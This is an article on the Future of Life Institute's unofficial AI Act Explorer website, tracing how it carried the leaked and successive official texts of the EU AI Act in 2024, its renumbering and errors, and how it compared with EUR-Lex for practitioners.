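# The AI Act Explorer on artificialintelligenceact.eu

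## The AI Act's text and where it could be read before February 2024

The AI Act Explorer is a free website for reading and searching the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, runs it as part of a larger site, artificialintelligenceact.eu. It is not an official source, and its front page, *The AI Act Explorer*, describes it as "not associated with the European Union". European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024), a guide to documents about the law, lists FLI's site under commentary and analysis, apart from the official links. The Explorer appeared in early 2024, before the EU had adopted the law, when the text was hard to obtain and even harder to read.

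The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, it prohibits some systems, allows "high-risk" ones if they meet a set of requirements, imposes transparency duties on others and leaves the rest unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots run on, with stricter duties for the most capable.

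### Articles, recitals and annexes

The published law has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes, according to *AI Act User Friendly Version*, an edition by the Portuguese law firm VdA. The articles contain the binding rules. The recitals are numbered paragraphs before the articles that give the legislators' reasons. They impose no duties, but lawyers and courts use them to interpret the articles. The annexes come at the end and contain lists and technical schedules. Many articles cannot be understood without the annex they refer to, although FLI's front page calls the annexes "supplementary information".

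A company that sells software for screening job applicants needs to consult the law's articles, annexes and recitals to find out whether its product is high-risk. Article 6(2) classifies the AI systems in Annex III as high-risk but names no uses itself. Wiggin's *AI Act* summarises the areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 6 also contains an exemption, which White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* describes as it stood in January 2024. A listed system was exempt if it posed no significant risk of harm, for instance because it did not materially influence the outcome of a decision, but systems that profile people were never exempt. According to Baker McKenzie's *What does the Act say, and what has changed*, the legislators explained what material influence means in the recitals. In a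 printed copy, these three parts of the law lie more than a hundred pages apart.

The company must then find out when its duties begin, and here EU law separates two dates that everyday speech runs together. A law enters into force on the day it begins to exist as law. It applies from the day on which people have to obey it, and different parts may apply from different days. The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on the twentieth day after that, 1 August 2024, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* sets out. On that day no company yet had to respect any of its prohibitions. The wording of 2024, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and then listed exceptions:

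| Part of the Act | Date of application in the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Chapters I and II (general provisions and prohibited practices) | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties, bodies that assess conformity | 2 August 2025 |
| Everything without a date of its own, including Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 6(1), on AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover | 2 August 2027 |

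An amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The original timetable was already awkward to use because Article 113 identifies most of the rules only by chapter and section number, so a reader who did not know what Chapter V contained had to look it up.

### Which text counts

The legally binding text of the AI Act is the one in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, which is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's public website for its law. According to EUR-Lex's *Access the Official Journal*, only the electronic edition has had legal effect since July 2013; before that, the print edition did. Since 1 October 2023, each act has been published individually, with the PDF as the authentic form. The Publications Office, which produces the gazette, adds an electronic signature to each edition, and according to its *Legal notice*,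 readers can check that signature to make sure nobody has altered the file. The authentic text of the AI Act is therefore a signed PDF in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Other versions, including the web-page version of the same text, are provided for convenience.

An amended EU law is awkward to read in the Official Journal, because an amending act consists largely of instructions to replace a phrase or insert a point. EUR-Lex therefore also offers consolidated versions, which merge a law with its later amendments and corrections into one document and tag each passage with the act it came from. According to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, the merging strictly follows the amending act's instructions and doesn't change the content. EUR-Lex also states that "Consolidated texts have no legal effect" and serve only as documentation. An act without amendments or corrections has no consolidated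 version.

A consolidated version comes from the EU's own publisher, which is a strong reason to trust it, but it has no more legal force than a careful private copy, and this affects how much weight to give the word "unofficial". Lawyers were used to working from texts without legal force and checking the authentic version when it mattered, but in the winter of 2023–24 there was no authentic version to check.

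### Three positions and a deal without a text

EU laws of this kind begin with a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle on their own version, and negotiators from the three institutions then work out a shared version in closed talks called trilogues. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note from the Council's presidency to the member states' ambassadors, gives the dates for the AI Act. The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council agreed its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, the day of the first trilogue. Four more trilogues followed, the last from 6 to 8 December 2023, and the institutions announced a political agreement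 on 9 December.

EUR-Lex's *Frequently asked questions* (2018) explains that the site holds preparatory documents as well as finished laws, so a determined reader could partly follow the Act's progress. But each of the public texts was one institution's opening position. Taylor Wessing (2024) noted in the week of the leak that the most recent one was the Parliament's set of amendments from June 2023, by then seven months old. It was also the first version to reflect the arrival of ChatGPT, and general-purpose models were among the issues on which negotiators later changed their positions most.

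Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows how much people wanted a single text. During the final negotiations, it set the three versions side by side in a table and added a column of possible compromise wording, which a language tool had generated from the other three. The added column was a reasonable aid to thinking about the negotiation, but it was only a guess at the final text.

The December deal did not help much, because the negotiators had agreed on the politics and left part of the drafting for later. According to the Council of the European Union, officials spent January 2024 bringing the recitals into line with the articles. Baker McKenzie's lawyers say the political talks had not covered the recitals in detail, so these passages, which guide interpretation, were among the last to be worked out. Until then the public had press releases, which were not a reliable substitute for the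 text. The Council's December announcement put the maximum fine for supplying incorrect information at 1.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, but White & Case found a figure of 1% in the draft itself.

### The leak of 22 January 2024

Member states received the full draft on Sunday 21 January 2024. A working party was due to discuss it on 24 January, and their ambassadors planned to vote on 2 February. Two versions leaked on 22 January, and *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes both. Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news outlet Euractiv, posted the negotiators' 892-page working table. Its four columns showed the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement with its changes marked. Shortly afterwards Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the Parliament,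 shared a 258-page version that contained only the agreed text. People called this the "consolidated" text because it reduced the four columns to one. It was unrelated to the consolidated versions on EUR-Lex.

The shorter document was an improvement but still uninviting. Its first 82 pages were recitals, according to Lewis Silkin's *Updated draft of the EU AI Act leaked* (2024), so a reader who wanted the prohibitions had to read or skip those first. The Austrian law firm Schoenherr circulated a copy, *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), whose heading calls the text both "DRAFT" and "Final draft". It opens with a row number and a note on which institution's wording the line came from, both left over from the table.

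Negotiators had inserted new provisions between old ones without renumbering, so the rules on general-purpose models were in Articles 52a to 52e, the definition of a deep fake was in Article 3, point 44bI, and the recital on copyright summaries was 60k. White & Case cautioned in a footnote that these numbers might change in the final version. If they did, any memo that cited them would need to be revised.

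Specialists reading quickly could make substantive errors. The IAPP report, written on the day, described it as a surprise that duties for high-risk systems would start only 36 months after entry into force. The Council's note and White & Case's later analysis both show that this was too broad. The 36-month period covered only high-risk systems under Article 6(1) and the draft's Annex II, the list of product safety laws. Systems in Annex III fell under the general 24-month rule. If the maker of the hiring software had relied on the report, it would have believed it had a year more than the draft gave it. To get this right, a reader had to follow a reference in a 258-page file from the article on dates to Article 6(1), and from there to an annex. The report also says that parts of the law would "enter into force" in phases, where it means "apply".

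On Friday 26 January, the Belgian presidency of the Council sent the official compromise text to the member states. Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) took this as a clear sign that they would vote on that wording. But the document was marked LIMITE, the Council's label for papers not meant for general release, and it described the text as still "subject to revision by the lawyer linguists", the officials who check a law's wording across languages. The Council released the text to the public only after the ambassadors had approved it on 2 February. The public therefore had no official text of the agreement for eight weeks after the deal. For the last two of those weeks, the best available version was a leak that law firms described with words like "presumed" and "not necessarily final".

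### FLI's site before the Explorer

When the leak came, artificialintelligenceact.eu had been online for more than two years. Its oldest dated page is Uuk (2021), *The AI Act*, of 27 August 2021. Eryk (2021), *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, dated 28 September, led with FLI's views on the Act but did not mention a website. Gilgallon (2021), *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, referred readers to "the dedicated website we recently launched". The web copy of that issue is dated December, but the text must be older because it invites applications due on 29 October. The public launch was therefore most likely in September or October 2021, with the August page perhaps prepared in advance.

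FLI had a stake in the law it was presenting. It had published a position paper on 4 August 2021, and its recommendations that year included banning manipulative AI and adding large language models to the high-risk list. The October newsletter recommended the new website in the same item as the position paper, directly after it. The site's stated purpose was more neutral. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* gives it as "up-to-date developments and analyses" of the proposed law, and names FLI as the organisation behind the site. This background matters a good deal for commentary but less for a copy of the legal text, which anyone can compare with the original if one is available.

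Risto Uuk, an FLI policy researcher who had earlier researched trustworthy AI for the Commission, set up the site, according to Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*. He also writes its best-known product, the EU AI Act Newsletter, which summarizes news and opinion on the law every two weeks. An early issue, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19*, included reports on demands to prohibit certain uses of AI in migration control and on a small-business association's support for an EU AI Office. The newsletter was useful for following the debate over the Act but less useful for finding the current wording of a given article.

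The site provided the Act's text as a list of files. In early 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *Documents* page was a copy of a collection by Kai Zenner, head of office to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, sorted by institution and date. The Council's part alone had 20 documents from November 2021 to November 2022. Having them together was useful because such papers did not always reach the public through official routes. In June 2022, for example, the monitoring group Statewatch published a full Council draft, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act consolidated version of the Presidency's compromise text*, the day before officials were to discuss it. The list dated the Commission's proposal to April 2022, a year late. A bigger problem was that many of the files covered only a few articles each. To trace Article 10, on the data used to train high-risk systems, a reader had to know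 that the French presidency's paper of 13 January 2022 dealt with Articles 8 to 15, open it, and then find the article again in each later full draft.

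## From leaked draft to Official Journal text, February to July 2024

The Explorer gave each article, recital and annex its own web page, so a reader looking for Article 10 no longer had to know which Council paper contained it. FLI had the tool online by 15 February 2024, the date of the first entry in the changelog at the foot of its landing page. The EU did not publish the law until 12 July, and its institutions issued several versions in the meantime. Readers can work out which versions the Explorer carried, and when, from the changelog and stored copies of the landing page.

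### The sequence of versions

FLI began with the leaked draft. On 21 February, *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), a notice from the picture agency trade body CEPIC, recommended the Explorer for reading the "complete final draft" of 21 January. That draft was already out of date, because the official text of 2 February had been made public. The AI-Regulation Chair, a research group in Grenoble, says in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) that it had turned the official text into a PDF with clickable contents by 19 February.

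The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later switched to the text of 2 February. A copy of the landing page stored on 27 April lists that text as the source, but the changelog has no entry for the switch. It probably happened between 21 and 26 February, since several articles added on 26 February have numbers that are not in the leaked draft.

Two committees of the European Parliament endorsed the text on 13 February, according to the first instalment of the Grenoble series, *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024). The full Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Members voted before the EU's legal experts had checked the wording, as Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) notes. The experts' corrections followed in April in a corrigendum, which was a complete new text rather than the short list of errors that a corrigendum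 often is. It corrected the language, numbering and references, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). No member objected to it at the April session, which counted as approval.

The European Parliament and the Council issued another version on 14 May, and the Council approved the law on 21 May. The regulation is dated 13 June and appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

| Official text | Date (2024) | On the Explorer | Delay |
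|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft | 21 January | By 15 February | At most 25 days |
| Provisional agreement | 2 February | Probably 21 to 26 February | About 3 weeks |
| Parliament's adopted text | 13 March | 11 April (names, numbers and order only) | 29 days |
| Corrigendum | 19 April by FLI's label, 16 April by the document | 2 May | 13 or 16 days |
| Official Journal text | 12 July | 24 July | 12 days |

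The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the corrigendum the version of 19 April, but the Spanish text, the European Parliament's *Corrección de errores de la Posición del Parlamento Europeo* (2024), is dated 16 April, and both DataGuidance and the Grenoble group give that as the day of publication. The longer delay, counted from 16 April, is therefore the fairer figure. FLI's label for the final text, "Official Journal version of 13 June 2024", is also slightly inaccurate, because 13 June is the date of the regulation and the Official Journal published it a month later.

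When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) loaded the corrigendum into the Explorer on 2 May, it told readers that the content was "unlikely to change any further". It recorded no update for the text of 14 May. On 22 July, FLI's newsletter announced the Act's official publication, according to the listing in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*. FLI updated the Explorer to the published text on 24 July, eight days before the law entered into force.

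### Article 52c becomes Article 53

The negotiators had inserted so many articles with numbers such as 52a that the numbering became inconsistent. Karim Ginena's reformatted copy of the leaked draft, which opens with a warning about "many mistakes" in the original, has two articles numbered 68a, one on support for testing AI systems and the other on the right to lodge a complaint. Seven more articles had letters instead of numbers. Articles 19 and 22 contained only the word "deleted".

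On 7 February, Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) predicted that the remaining amendments would be purely editorial, such as consecutive renumbering. The text that the Parliament adopted in March used whole numbers throughout. It also renamed titles as chapters and chapters as sections.

Only some articles changed number. Article 5, on prohibited practices, kept its number. So did Articles 36 to 43, because by that point in the text the deletions had cancelled out the insertions. The duties of deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, moved from Article 29 to Article 26. Anyone who checked a few old references and found them correct could easily have assumed the rest were too.

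Article 52c of the draft set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The search company Algolia put that draft into a searchable tool, and Algolia's *Article 52c* still had the old number in June 2026. These duties are in Article 53 of the final law, as the European Commission's *Article 53* confirms. The draft's Article 53 covered regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing AI systems, and it became Article 57. A memo from February 2024 that cites Article 53 is therefore about sandboxes, but a reader who looks up that number today will find the duties of model providers, with no warning that the articles were renumbered.

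Several cross-references inside the draft were wrong or unfinished. Article 52c required model providers to draw up documentation according to "Annex XX" and "Annex XY", which were placeholders for Annexes IXa and IXb in Ginena's copy. The heading of Annex IXa referred back to "Article C", apparently an earlier name for Article 52c, but by then Article C was also the name of an unrelated article on warnings from a scientific panel. Article 52c also mentioned codes of practice under "Article E", but the codes were in Article 52e, and the Article E in Ginena's contents list concerned the power to evaluate models. The final wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*, refers to Annexes XI and XII and to Article 56.

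### New addresses and a hybrid text

Each provision's web address on the Explorer includes the provision's number, as on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 17*, so FLI had to change the addresses along with the headings. On 11 April it renamed and reordered the titles, chapters, articles and recitals to match the Parliament's text of 13 March. On 16 April it updated the references and links inside the provisions to use the new names and addresses.

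During the five days in between, a provision could still refer to another by its old number. A link meant for the old Article 53 could have opened the page on model providers without showing an error. The changelog does not mention any redirects for outside links, such as bookmarks or links in law firms' articles.

FLI had no control over copies of its material elsewhere. On 14 March, the day after the Parliament's vote, a law blog reprinted FLI's February summary of the Act in *The Control of the Self and the Autonomous Virtual Collective Self* (2024). The summary gave a 36-month period for high-risk systems "under Annex II", the list of product safety laws. In the new numbering, that list is Annex I, and Annex II lists criminal offences.

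The April changes also left the Explorer with a text that didn't exactly match any official draft. FLI had applied the March names, numbers and order to the February wording, and had added new articles and important fixes from later versions. It acknowledged on the landing page that the text was "a hybrid of multiple drafts". Three weeks later, on 2 May, FLI replaced the whole text with the corrigendum.

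### Missing provisions and other errors

On 26 February FLI added eleven articles, nine recitals and a point in Article 2 that had been missing from the Explorer. One of the eleven articles was Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions. A company needs the definition of "AI system" to tell whether the Act covers its software, and the definitions of "provider" and "deployer" to tell which duties apply to it.

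The definitions may have been on the site all along, but under Article 2. On 15 February FLI updated the definition of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, and recorded the change as one to Article 2. Ginena's contents list similarly skips from Article 2 to Article 4b, twelve pages later, and omits Articles 66 and 68, which FLI also had to add. The most likely explanation is that the leaked file's formatting hid these headings, so Article 3 ran on from Article 2 on the Explorer. Readers could then have found the definitions by scrolling through Article 2, but not by looking for Article 3.

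Seven of the other missing articles were numbered 68f to 68k and 68m. They almost certainly correspond to articles A to F and H in the leaked draft, since both sequences skip a letter in the same place. These articles covered enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, including the powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes. In its first weeks, the Explorer probably contained these companies' duties but not the means of enforcing them. This was a serious omission because the rules on general-purpose models were the newest part of the law and the hardest for readers to reconstruct from older drafts.

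On 15 February, FLI made another correction prompted by a reader, fixing an error in Recital 8a "as explained here by Aleksandr Tiulkanov". The note linked to his explanation but did not describe the mistake. Tiulkanov is an AI governance consultant who teaches courses on the Act and formerly worked at the Council of Europe (Tiulkanov, 2025). Because the error was in a recital, it could at most have misled people about how to interpret the articles. FLI also asked readers to report important changes it had missed. This was sensible for a small team, but it meant that some errors would stay online until a knowledgeable person noticed them.

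FLI took less care over the text around the law. The landing page said that the Act "consists of 12 main titles", and still did in August 2026. The final Act has 13 chapters and no titles. The figure was doubtful even for the January draft, which had Titles I to XII plus a Title VIIIA, on general-purpose models, between IV and V. Another page, *The Act Texts*, had a worse error. In February 2026 it still described the "Final draft" of January 2024 as the version that would probably enter into force, a few paragraphs below a correct statement that the Official Journal text was final.

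### Labels and the value of an early text

FLI was open on the Explorer's landing page about which text it was using. The second paragraph gave the date, and further down the page listed the document's full title, its EU file number, the changelog and a statement that FLI had no connection with the EU. People who recommended the tool passed the date on. *Useful Resources from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)* (2024), a blog post of 18 May, said the Explorer was using the draft of 19 April "for the moment".

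FLI's landing page described the February text as "full", and CEPIC called it "complete" when, by FLI's later account, eleven articles were missing. In late April the top of the page still described the text as the full draft of 2 February, and only readers who scrolled past the table of contents learned that it was a hybrid. The site's home page, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, was less precise. A copy from 1 May offered the "full AI Act text" without a date and, further down, described the Act as "still in negotiations".

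Even so, the Explorer's dated, incomplete draft was good enough for early planning in February 2024. Other organisations were working from the same leak, including the US privacy group EPIC in its *Summary*. The maker of the hiring software could start reading Article 6 and Annex III five months before the law appeared in the Official Journal. No company had to obey any of the Act before February 2025, so there was time to check early conclusions against the published text.

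It also mattered that FLI kept updating the Explorer. Algolia labelled its tool "Non-official, based on provisional agreement", but more than two years later the tool still contained the draft. The Grenoble group avoided the hybrid stage by publishing one PDF in February and another after the corrigendum, which was safer for anyone who needed to cite the text during April.

The draft was less reliable for exact wording, because some of the later changes were more than editorial. In Algolia's copy of Article 52c, a provider that did not follow an approved code of practice had to show the Commission another adequate way of complying only if its model posed "systemic risks", the category for the most capable models. The published Article 53 applies this rule to all providers of general-purpose models, and also covers those that do not comply with a European harmonised standard. A company with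 a less capable model that relied on the draft would have concluded that the rule did not apply to it.

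## How the Explorer linked provisions, and why practitioners used it instead of EUR-Lex

From 24 July 2024, the Explorer and EUR-Lex both offered the Official Journal text of the Act for free. Anyone who still chose the Explorer did so for what FLI had added around the text. The page for Article 5, on prohibited practices, had nearly all of these additions, and a copy from September 2025 shows how they worked.

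### The Article 5 page

Each article had its own web address, so a lawyer could send a client a link to just the prohibitions. The page also had a table of contents for the whole Act, which the client could use to go to Article 6 or the annexes.

On artificialintelligenceact.eu, a box above the text of Article 5 gave the date 2 February 2025 and two notes on its origin: "According to: Article 113(a)" and "Inherited from: Chapter II". The notes were useful because Article 113, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* (2024) reproduces, gives this date for whole chapters and does not mention Article 5. FLI had already looked up the chapter, and the notes let readers check the result.

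FLI labelled the date in the box "Date of entry into force", although it was the date of application. Professionals made the same mistake. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act are you ready for 2 February 2025* (2025) correctly said that most provisions "will apply" from August 2026, but its next sentence said Article 5 would come "into force" in February. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act begins to take effect* (2025) used the same wording for Chapters I and II. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has a help page on the difference, titled *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* The mistake did little harm here, since a company that stopped a prohibited practice by the date in the box was on time.

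The box was less helpful on enforcement. Chapter XII sets out the Act's fines, which according to VdA can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but it applied only from 2 August 2025. For the six months before that, companies had to obey Article 5 although the Act's fines were not yet available. Readers could not learn this from the Article 5 page and had to check the site's separate timeline or Article 113.

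### The summaries

A short summary came next, with the note "Generated by CLaiRK, edited by us". CLaiRK is an AI tool for navigating AI rules. Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss non-profit project that tracks digital policy, set out to build it in the first half of 2024. FLI credits Digital Policy Alert with the AI-generated summaries of the Act's articles.

The summary of Article 5 was easy to read but broader than the law in several places. Its list of prohibited systems included those that "evaluate or classify people based on their social behavior or personal traits". Software that ranks job applicants does that, so its maker could have concluded that the product was illegal. The binding text prohibits such scoring only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The Act generally treats recruitment software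 as high-risk, not prohibited.

The summary also left out other qualifications. The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and the ban on inferring emotions at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The summary mentioned exceptions for law enforcement, "such as searching for missing persons", but not the ban they apply to, which covers live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places. A human at FLI had edited the summary but had not caught these problems. The full text was directly below, but a hurried reader might not have reached it.

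### Recital links

In the text of the article, FLI placed links to recitals after individual points. A reader who wanted to know how to interpret the ban on social scoring, in point (c), found "Related: Recital 31" at the end of it. The page had these links:

| Part of Article 5 | Subject | Linked recitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) and 1(b) | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerabilities | 29 |
| 1(c) | Social scoring | 31 |
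| 1(d) | Predicting crime from profiling alone | 42 |
| 1(e) | Scraping facial images | 43 |
| 1(f) | Inferring emotions at work and in education | 44 |
| 1(g) | Sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data | 30 |
| 1(h) | Live biometric identification in public by law enforcement | 32, 33, 38 to 41 |
| 2 to 5 | Conditions for that use | One each from 34 to 37, plus 38 to 41 |
| 6 and 7 | Annual reports on that use | 38 to 41 |
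| 8 | Prohibitions in other EU laws | None |

The links were more useful because the recitals do not follow the order of the points. For example, recital 30 explains point (g), and recital 42 explains point (d).

The Act has no table that pairs recitals with articles, and most recitals do not name the provision they explain, so each link was an editorial judgement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser whose document collection it had copied before, with an "Article-Recital matrix" that lists such pairings. Zenner was well placed to make one, having worked in the Parliament while it negotiated the law. But FLI lists the matrix among resources that "inspired or informed" its tools, so it is not clear how closely the links followed it.

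Most of the links on the Article 5 page are easy to defend, but a few depended on judgement. FLI linked Recitals 38 to 41 from seven places. Two of the four concern the special positions of Ireland and Denmark, according to their openings in *AI Act — Table of Contents*, so readers elsewhere could mostly ignore them. Recital 40 names the provisions it concerns, including points (d) and (g), but FLI did not link to it from those points. Paragraph 8 had no link, although Recital 45 also says that the Act leaves prohibitions in other EU laws untouched. A missing link is a greater risk than an unnecessary one, because readers may conclude that no recital is relevant.

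The links also did not extend beyond the Act. The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, and they have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Like the recitals, the guidelines are not binding, but they cover the prohibitions at much greater length. The Article 5 page did not mention them in September 2025, so a company relying on it would have found the legislators' short explanation of social scoring but not the Commission's longer one.

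Like FLI, other publishers matched recitals to articles. VdA's edition cross-references recitals, articles and annexes and has an index at the end. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*, part of the law firm's own online navigator, prints the full text of the "Corresponding Recitals" below the article. This saves the reader a click, but Article 6 has at least twelve of them, and Recital 57, on recruitment software, is eleventh. FLI's links from single points took a reader interested in recruitment software to the right passage faster, but they required finer and more debatable judgements about which recitals belonged with which point.

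### Translations

The Explorer also had translations, including a Japanese one provided by Citadel AI. A notice for translated pages labeled the text "a machine-generated translation" and linked to the official version. FLI's English pages contain the same notice, probably hidden from view, and it was still in the Chapter I page in July 2026.

Japanese is not an official EU language, so any Japanese translation of the Act had to be unofficial. Readers got an alternative in March 2025, when the Japanese copyright centre CRIC announced a complete translation in *EU AI 規則の全訳を公表します* (2025). A lawyer made it by comparing the English and French versions.

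For Europeans, a machine translation was harder to justify, because the EU publishes authentic versions in all its official languages. These versions can also contain mistakes, but the EU formally corrects them. The Swedish text, for example, received a corrigendum on 9 October 2025, which EUR-Lex's *Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) incorporates. A Swedish company could use a machine translation to find the relevant provisions, but it had to take the wording from EUR-Lex.

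### One question on two sites

Suppose a compliance officer wants to know from what date the Act's ban on social scoring applies and what guidance the Act gives on it. The officer opens Article 5 in the Explorer, reads the date at the top, scrolls to point (c) and clicks on Recital 31. The recital explains that the ban covers private companies as well as public authorities, which point (c) does not spell out, and that it does not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. The officer has opened two pages and did not need to know how the Act is organised.

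EUR-Lex has the whole Act on a single web page. The officer opens the contents list, clicks on Article 5 and finds the same point (c), but without a reference to any recital. Searching the page for "social scor" leads to Recital 31 almost as quickly as FLI's link, because the recital and the article use nearly the same words. Searching works less well when the wording differs or is so common that it returns dozens of results.

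The date takes longer to find on EUR-Lex. The site marks the Act as "In force", which has been true since August 2024 but does not show whether Article 5 applies. EUR-Lex's *Seeing more information about your document* explains that a separate tab lists an act's dates. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a page on a third-party site that appears to reproduce these data, gives 2 February 2025 as a date of "Partial application" and refers to Article 113(a), but it does not name the provisions concerned. The officer therefore has to read Article 113 and then check that Article 5 is in Chapter II. EUR-Lex does use the correct term for the date, unlike FLI's box.

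Both routes lead to the same answer, and an experienced EU lawyer would need only a few minutes for either. The Explorer saves more time for people who do not know the Act's structure or who look up many provisions in a row.

### What EUR-Lex could do

Like the Explorer, EUR-Lex has links to particular sections, which readers can copy from the contents list, according to EUR-Lex's *Interacting with a document*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) used such links in a paper to cite Articles 56, 95 and 96. A EUR-Lex link opens the whole Act at the right place, whereas FLI's opened a short page with only that article. The difference is one of comfort and is most noticeable on a phone.

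EUR-Lex also improved while the Explorer was in use. In November 2024, EUR-Lex (2024) announced a better contents list for documents that use the European Legislation Identifier, a standard format for publishing laws online. The list shows article titles and links to the recitals. The AI Act has such an identifier, so the gap between the two sites was smaller in early 2025 than in summer 2024.

The search box on EUR-Lex is meant for finding documents across all EU law, though it accepts exact phrases and wildcards, as a copy of its AI Act page on Longterm Wiki shows. A reader who already had the Act open there was better off using the browser's own search function. FLI's landing page offered a search for the relevant parts of this one law.

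EUR-Lex was the better choice for several professional tasks. It can display up to three languages side by side, which helps a lawyer who suspects that an odd phrase is a translation problem. Registered users can receive an email whenever someone updates a document. The information tab links to corrigenda, amending acts and court judgments that affect a law, none of which appeared on FLI's Article 5 page. EUR-Lex also had an experimental feature, limited at first to documents of up to 900 KB, that linked the text of a law to other laws it mentions.

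### Why practitioners chose the Explorer

The best-documented reason for using the Explorer instead of EUR-Lex is that it had the agreed text before EUR-Lex had the final law. CEPIC recommended it for reading that text in February 2024. This reason no longer applied once EUR-Lex published the final law in July 2024, and there is little evidence for any later reason.

Christakis, Pinto and Raj (2025), a guide to AI Act tools that the research group in Grenoble published on 26 February 2025, omits the Explorer, although one would expect to find it there. It presents 24 tools, including five hosted by the IAPP and five from law firms, but none by FLI. The omission does not prove much, because Christakis, Pinto and Raj were mainly interested in charts and used their own PDF for the one category that would have suited the Explorer, full texts with an interactive contents list. Still, the three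 specialists set out to collect the most useful resources and did not think they had to include the Explorer.

In the third part of *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, from May 2024, the Grenoble group explained that its clickable contents list was for practitioners and academics who had to find their way through a "lengthy and complex" law. The same need probably led many people to use the Explorer instead of the plain text, but the group was describing its own product.

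Links from other sites show how people used FLI's pages. In July 2025 the compliance firm Dastra published a post on the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. For the legal basis of each duty, it linked to the Explorer's pages for Articles 3, 53 and 55, and also to the page for Chapter V. Separate article pages are most convenient for this use, because readers who click on "Article 53" go straight to that article and can check the claim. Dastra did not explain why it preferred these pages to EUR-Lex.

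Scholars also linked to the site, though not always to the Explorer. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic text about Article 5, uses artificialintelligenceact.eu as an archive, citing it as the source for the Commission's 2021 proposal. The European Sources Online guide also pointed to the site as a whole.

In August 2026, FLI stated on the site's landing page that "more than 150k users" visited every month, a much larger audience than these examples suggest. FLI did not explain how it counted them, and the number covers the whole site, including the timeline, a tool for checking which duties apply to a company, a ten-minute summary of the Act and dozens of articles on subjects from whistleblowing to jobs at the AI Office. Some of these visitors may never have opened the Explorer. The figure is good evidence that the site had a wide audience, but it doesn't show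 how many visitors were lawyers or compliance officers, or whether they also used EUR-Lex.

The recital links and date boxes are plausible reasons for choosing the Explorer because they save work that EUR-Lex leaves to the reader. The site's other tools probably helped too, since someone who learned from the compliance checker that Article 26 applied to their company could go straight to the text. FLI may know more about practitioners' reasons because it asks visitors for feedback and says it has built many of its resources in response, but its landing page does not report that feedback.

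A simpler possibility is that many practitioners never chose between the Explorer and EUR-Lex. Someone who follows a blog post's link to the Explorer and finds a readable text there has little reason to look for another one. It matters whether such readers know who runs the site.

### An address that looks official

Private organisations can register .eu addresses, but the EU's institutions use a narrower domain. EUR-Lex displays a banner with the text "All official European Union website addresses are in the europa.eu domain". Few people are likely to remember this when they see the complete law on a site called artificialintelligenceact.eu.

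Dastra, a compliance company, wrongly called the timeline on FLI's site "the official timeline" in a post that sent readers there for more about the dates. The dates in the post were correct, so the mistake had no immediate consequences. It could have had some if the law had changed and Dastra's clients had waited for FLI to update its page.

A .eu address doesn't guarantee that a site is accurate either. The welcome page of ai-act-law.eu, an unrelated site with the Act in English and German, gives the law's number as 2024/168 instead of 2024/1689. It also refers readers to Article 133 for the dates of application, but the Act has only 113 articles.

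The Article 5 page identified FLI through an email address for feedback and linked to the official text. But the statement that the tool had no connection with the EU was near the bottom of the landing page, below the contents list and the numbers of all 180 recitals, and the Article 5 page did not repeat it. People who followed a link to a single article, as Dastra's readers did, could use the Explorer for months without seeing the disclaimer.

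## The Commission's own explorer, the amended Act and the rebuilt tool, October 2025 to December 2026

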